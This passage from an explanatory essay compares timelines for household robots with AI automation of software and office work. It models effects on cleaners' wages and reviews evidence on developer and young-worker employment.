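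Waymo took 11 years to get from tests on public roads to a driverless service open to the public, and 15 years to reach the point where Holson could buy a ride. Physical Intelligence showed a robot cleaning in unfamiliar homes in 2025. The same delays from that demonstration would put a household robot that works alone between 2036 and 2040, well after Holson's earliest date and Levine's median. Household robots could arrive sooner, because mistakes in chores such as making a bed are not fatal and suppliers can start with remote help. They could also take longer, because they have to handle objects that a car only has to avoid.

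Software has almost no delay between a new capability and its use, because customers can use a new model on the day of its release. Suppose a forecaster expects a capability to take five years, and it takes two and a half. If customers can use it immediately, they wait half as long as expected. If turning it into a safe and reliable robot takes another eight years, they wait 10.5 years instead of 13, only 19% less. So even if forecasters are underestimating robot models as badly as they underestimated coding models, their dates for household robots should be off by a smaller proportion, unless better models also shorten the work of making robots reliable.

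## What the order means for jobs and wages

If machines take over most office work, including software engineering, years before they can clean a house, people who do physical work could gain or lose in the meantime. Cheaper mental work makes physical work more valuable, because the two are often needed together. But displaced office workers would also look for physical jobs, which would push wages for those jobs down.

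### An economy with two sectors

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a Brookings working paper by Kording and Marinescu (2025), models both forces. Its intelligence sector covers everything people can do without being physically present, such as writing software. Its physical sector covers cooking and cleaning, but also surgery and classroom teaching. Firms in the model automate the intelligence sector first because AI gets cheaper much faster than machinery does. Kording and Marinescu estimate that the price of a given AI task halves about every six months, whereas industrial robots took 30 years to fall from over $100,000 to about $20,000. Unitree's humanoids have become cheaper much faster than industrial robots did, so robots may not always lag so far behind AI.

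The economy's output is

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where P and I are the outputs of the physical and intelligence sectors, τ is the weight of the physical sector, and ρ measures how easily one sector's output can replace the other's. If ρ is negative, the two are complements, like a cook and a recipe. Better recipes improve dinner only up to a point if nobody adds cooks, so output has a ceiling however much AI the economy has. Kording and Marinescu call this *intelligence saturation*.

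Workers move freely between the sectors, so both pay the same wage. With the paper's baseline values, the wage is

w = 0.06(Y/β)^1.67,

where β is the share of workers in the physical sector. Automation raises Y, but it also raises β as office workers change jobs. The wage rises as long as output grows faster than the physical workforce. Solving the model at several levels of automation gives the following results.

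| Intelligence tasks automated | Workers in the physical sector | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 14% | 48% | 2.3 | 0.85 |
| One third | 62% | 3.1 | 0.86 |
| 80% | 87% | 4.1 | 0.79 |
| All | 100% | 4.4 | 0.70 |

Automating the first third of the tasks multiplies output by about 4.1 and the physical workforce by 3.4, so the wage rises by about a third. Automating the rest increases output by another 42% but the physical workforce by another 61%, and the wage falls back to slightly above its starting level. Workers' share of output drops from 86% to 16%, a decline similar to the one in Restrepo's model.

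The 14% row uses Kording and Marinescu's rough estimate of the share that earlier computing had already automated by 2018. If that estimate is right, wages are already near their peak. But the baseline assumes a large, fixed stock of AI that sits unused until firms start to automate, which exaggerates the early gains. It also leaves out later growth in AI, which can remove the decline in wages altogether. When Kording and Marinescu let the stock of AI double every 24 months while firms automated all intelligence tasks over five years, wages never fell. When the stock doubled every six months, wages rose quickly and then levelled off.

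Saturation prevents endless growth from AI alone, but in this model wages can still rise almost sevenfold once firms have automated every intelligence task. Ten times as much AI would raise the baseline wage from 0.70 to about 2.6, and an unlimited amount would raise it to about 4.8.

### What would help or hurt physical workers

A small change in how easily the sectors' outputs replace each other can determine whether full automation raises or lowers the wage. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), measures this as the percentage by which buyers shift their mix of two things when the relative price changes by 1%. The baseline elasticity is 0.6. At 0.5, full automation raises the wage from 0.64 to 0.81. At about 0.9, it cuts the wage from 0.67 to 0.43, because buyers switch from physical work to the intelligence sector's cheap output. Nobody has measured this elasticity directly. Kording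 and Marinescu took their baseline value from estimates of how easily manufacturers replace labour with capital.

Virtual products can replace some in-person services, as when a video course replaces a teacher for some students, but they cannot replace cleaning. Cleaners may therefore be better protected from this competition than other workers in the physical sector, though not from competition with displaced workers.

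More tools and machinery for physical workers would also raise wages. Doubling physical capital raises the baseline wage after full automation from 0.70 to 0.94. This assumes that the machines mostly make physical workers more productive, as a better vacuum cleaner does. A robot that does the cleaner's whole job would lower wages instead, but the simulations do not include one. The earlier estimate for a leased NEO replacing ten hours of work a week was $11.50 an hour. If a robot could reliably replace a cleaner at that price, few households would pay a cleaner much more.

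The effect on wages also depends on how many workers are displaced. Software developers made up about 1.4% of US employment in 2022 (Crane and Soto, *AI and Coder Employment*, 2026). Kording and Marinescu cite measures that put the share of workers in physical jobs between 30 and 44%. If every developer took a physical job, the physical workforce would grow by only 3 to 5%, so automating software alone would put little pressure on cleaners' wages. Automating most office work would put far more pressure on wages, especially in jobs that take little time to learn.

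The model also treats all workers as interchangeable, so it can't show a developer losing income while a cleaner gains. A developer who earns $65 an hour and takes a $17 cleaning job loses nearly three-quarters of their pay, even if cleaners' wages have risen. Many would look for better-paid work that requires a person to be present, such as teaching or nursing, and compete with cleaners only indirectly.

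### Employment of software developers

Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, put the number of software developers in the United States at a record 2.5 million in February, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, notes that developers also made up a larger share of the population and had slightly higher average pay in 2025 than in 2021.

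Growth in programmer employment has slowed, however. Crane and Soto, economists at the US Federal Reserve, studied jobs that involve a lot of programming. They adjusted for the growth or decline of each industry by assuming its proportion of programmers stayed the same. They estimated that, after this adjustment, programmer employment grew about three percentage points a year more slowly after ChatGPT's release than before it. Three years of such growth would leave employment about 9% below its earlier path, even if it never fell.

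Employment has fallen most among the youngest developers. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports a 20% fall for this group. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which uses payroll records from ADP, shows large declines for developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for the next-youngest groups, and growth among older developers.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found a similar pattern across the economy in ADP's records for 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. It ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work language models could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in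 the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Firms adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people rather than by laying people off. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly work alongside it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more easily replaces knowledge taught in schools and textbooks than knowledge gained through practice. Junior developers have much more of the first kind.

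Job listings give a mixed picture. Tech Times UK reports a 15% rise in US software listings, led by senior and AI-related roles. But *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026), which draws on openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide, found in November that demand for engineers had stalled. Listings are also a weak measure of hiring, because AI makes them easier to write and some employers post jobs they have little intention of filling.

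### Explanations other than AI

The timing of the decline raises doubts about AI as the only cause. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that AI models could do very little in 2022, and that the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March of that year, months before ChatGPT was released. According to two papers it cites, hiring in exposed occupations began to decline after the rate increases started but before ChatGPT's release. Fortune (2026) reports that critics, including economists at Google, challenged the payroll study as soon as its first version appeared.

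Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed. Without adjustment, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed.

| Adjustment | Gap for ages 22 to 25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
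| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 (not statistically significant) |

Interest rates barely matter in this test. But the test measures sensitivity to rates using earlier changes that mostly affected producers of goods, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on technology companies. Education matters much more, but its role is hard to interpret. Graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Alternatively, AI may be replacing the skills graduates learn, in which case adjusting for education hides part of AI's effect.

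Companies also hired heavily in exposed occupations during the pandemic. By mid-2020, relative employment of young people in the most exposed jobs had risen 13 points above its 2018 and 2019 level. It has since fallen 30 points. The end of over-hiring can explain the first 13 points of that fall, but not the 17 points below the earlier level. The gap persists when technology firms or computer occupations are excluded, which counts against explanations specific to the technology industry, such as a 2022 tax change that stopped firms from deducting software development costs immediately.

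That last test is less helpful for software. It shows that something besides the technology slump affected young people in other exposed jobs, such as customer service, but the slump could still explain much of the fall among young developers. With the broadest set of controls, the dashboard finds that declines in exposed occupations become statistically significant only in 2024, and it attributes the earlier declines mainly to causes other than AI. That timing fits what AI could do at the time better than a sudden effect in late 2022 would.

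The size of the gap is uncertain as well. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the payroll data but only two in the government's American Community Survey, which is much more representative. In professional, information and financial services, where many developers work, the gap was similar in both sources, at 23 and 21 points. AI probably explains some of the fall in junior hiring, and increasingly so since 2024, but the data do not show how much.

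Students may be responding to the worse prospects too, although the evidence is less direct. Undergraduate enrolment in the United States rose by 0.6% in autumn 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) reports that the number of master's students fell sharply. It lists uncertainty about AI in technology fields as one influence on enrolment, alongside high costs and limits on federal loans for graduate students. Enrolment reflects students' expectations, which may be wrong. If AI puts many students off software and demand for engineers then recovers, employers could face a shortage of graduates around 2030.

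### Cleaners and their pay

Cleaning is in the fifth of occupations least exposed to AI, and is one of the main jobs for women in that group. The dashboard gives no separate figures for cleaners, but between November 2022 and autumn 2026, employment of women aged 22 to 25 grew by 1.3% a year in this fifth and fell by 4.5% a year in the most exposed fifth. Employment grew more for young home health aides, whose work is also physical, than for older ones, while age made little difference for stock clerks.

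In the latest year, low exposure to AI did not protect young women from a weak job market. Their employment fell by 3.6% in the least exposed occupations and by 5.4% in the most exposed. That gap of 1.8 percentage points was smaller than the average of 5.8 since ChatGPT's release.

Base pay does not yet show either force in Kording and Marinescu's model. Pay in the least exposed occupations should be falling behind if displaced office workers are already crowding into physical jobs, and pulling ahead if cheap mental work is making physical work more valuable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in either direction. The two forces might be cancelling out, but more likely neither has had much time to take effect, since total employment in exposed jobs is still growing. The payroll data also cover only full-time employees of firms, so they miss most people who clean private homes.

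### Why a job can outlast its tasks

Automating a task reduces the labour needed for each unit of output, but it also makes the output cheaper, so customers may buy more of it. Bessen estimates that software output per US developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6% a year from 2022 to 2025. Employment still rose because total output grew faster, at about 9.3% a year.

In the earlier example of an hour's programming, a coding agent replaces 60 minutes of a developer's work with 20 minutes of checking, because half of the attempts fail and each result therefore takes two ten-minute checks on average. Employment then stays level only if customers buy three times as much software. The cost falls from $120 to $47.20, so if prices follow, demand has to grow by about 1.2% for each 1% fall in price. If each check took two minutes, a result would need only four minutes of human time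 and cost $15.20. Demand would then have to grow fifteenfold, or by about 1.3% for each 1% fall in price. As agents improve, compute makes up a larger share of the cost, so a given fall in price comes with a larger fall in labour per result. Once software needs no human time, higher demand will not preserve these jobs.

For now, developers spend most of their week on work other than coding. If agents did all the coding but nothing else, a developer who spends 11% of the week on it could produce only about 12% more. The remaining work, such as deciding what to build and confirming that it works, would then limit how much software a firm can make, so an hour of it would become more valuable. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) go further in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. The employment data support their claim that AI hasn't replaced engineers, but cannot establish their prediction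 that it won't, because agents are taking on more of the remaining work too.

Demand can also reach a limit. Nineteenth-century machines eliminated most of the labour needed to make cloth, yet textile employment grew for decades because people bought much more cloth. By the mid-twentieth century, Bessen writes, closets were full, so lower prices no longer raised demand enough to keep employment from falling. Nobody knows how close software is to that point. Crane and Soto expect demand to respond more in the long run than in the short run because firms need time to develop new products.

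Demand for cleaning may reach its limit sooner. A household that already has a weekly cleaner might pay for a second visit if the price halved, but is unlikely to pay for ten. But most households do their own cleaning, and many might pay for it if it became cheap. Robot cleaning could therefore grow a great deal while employing few people.

### Whether automated programming would speed up robotics

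If AI can do software engineering and research, it can also help develop robots. Household robots might then arrive sooner, shortening the period in which office work is cheap and housework still needs people.

Much of robotics is software, such as controllers and data pipelines, and coding agents can write a lot of it. They can also tune simulators, label recordings, and decide which demonstrations a company should collect next. But this speeds up only part of a project. Suppose a company needs ten years to turn a promising robot into a reliable product, and four of those go to programming, analysis and design. If AI did that work ten times as fast, the project would still take 6.4 years, and speeding up that work further could not bring the total below six.

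Better research could also shorten those six years by letting robots learn more from the same amount of physical experience. Dyna Robotics' model learned from a million hours of human video. An algorithm that learned as much from a tenth of the data would help as much as another nine million hours of recordings. A more accurate simulator of cloth or soft food would replace some physical trials with computation. If such advances halved the physical work in the example, the project would take 3.4 years. This is the strongest argument for a short gap, but it depends on research ideas whose arrival nobody can plan.

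Some physical tests can run in parallel. To be 95% confident that a robot has a serious accident in fewer than one chore in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000 chores in a row without one. If each chore takes half an hour, 30 robots could finish them in 50 hours. The company still has to build the robots, find suitable homes and repeat the tests after any major change to the design. Tests for wear are harder to speed up. A robot hand meant to last 10,000 hours takes almost 14 months to test if it runs day and night, although heavier loads can reveal some weaknesses earlier.

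Factories would then limit how fast robots spread. 1X's California plant has the capacity to make 10,000 robots a year. At that rate, supplying one robot to 1% of the roughly 130 million US households would take 130 years. If production doubled every year, it would take a little over seven. AI can help to design the plant and find cheaper parts, but suppliers still have to make the motors and builders still have to construct the plant.

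Wages also affect the gap. A household that pays a cleaning company $44 an hour breaks even on a leased NEO if the robot replaces 2.6 hours of work a week. If the company's price rose by a third, as wages do in the first part of Kording and Marinescu's baseline, 2 hours would be enough. If the price fell by 19%, as wages do in the second part, the robot would have to replace 3.2 hours. Displaced office workers could delay household robots by making human cleaners cheaper, while AI makes the robots easier to build.
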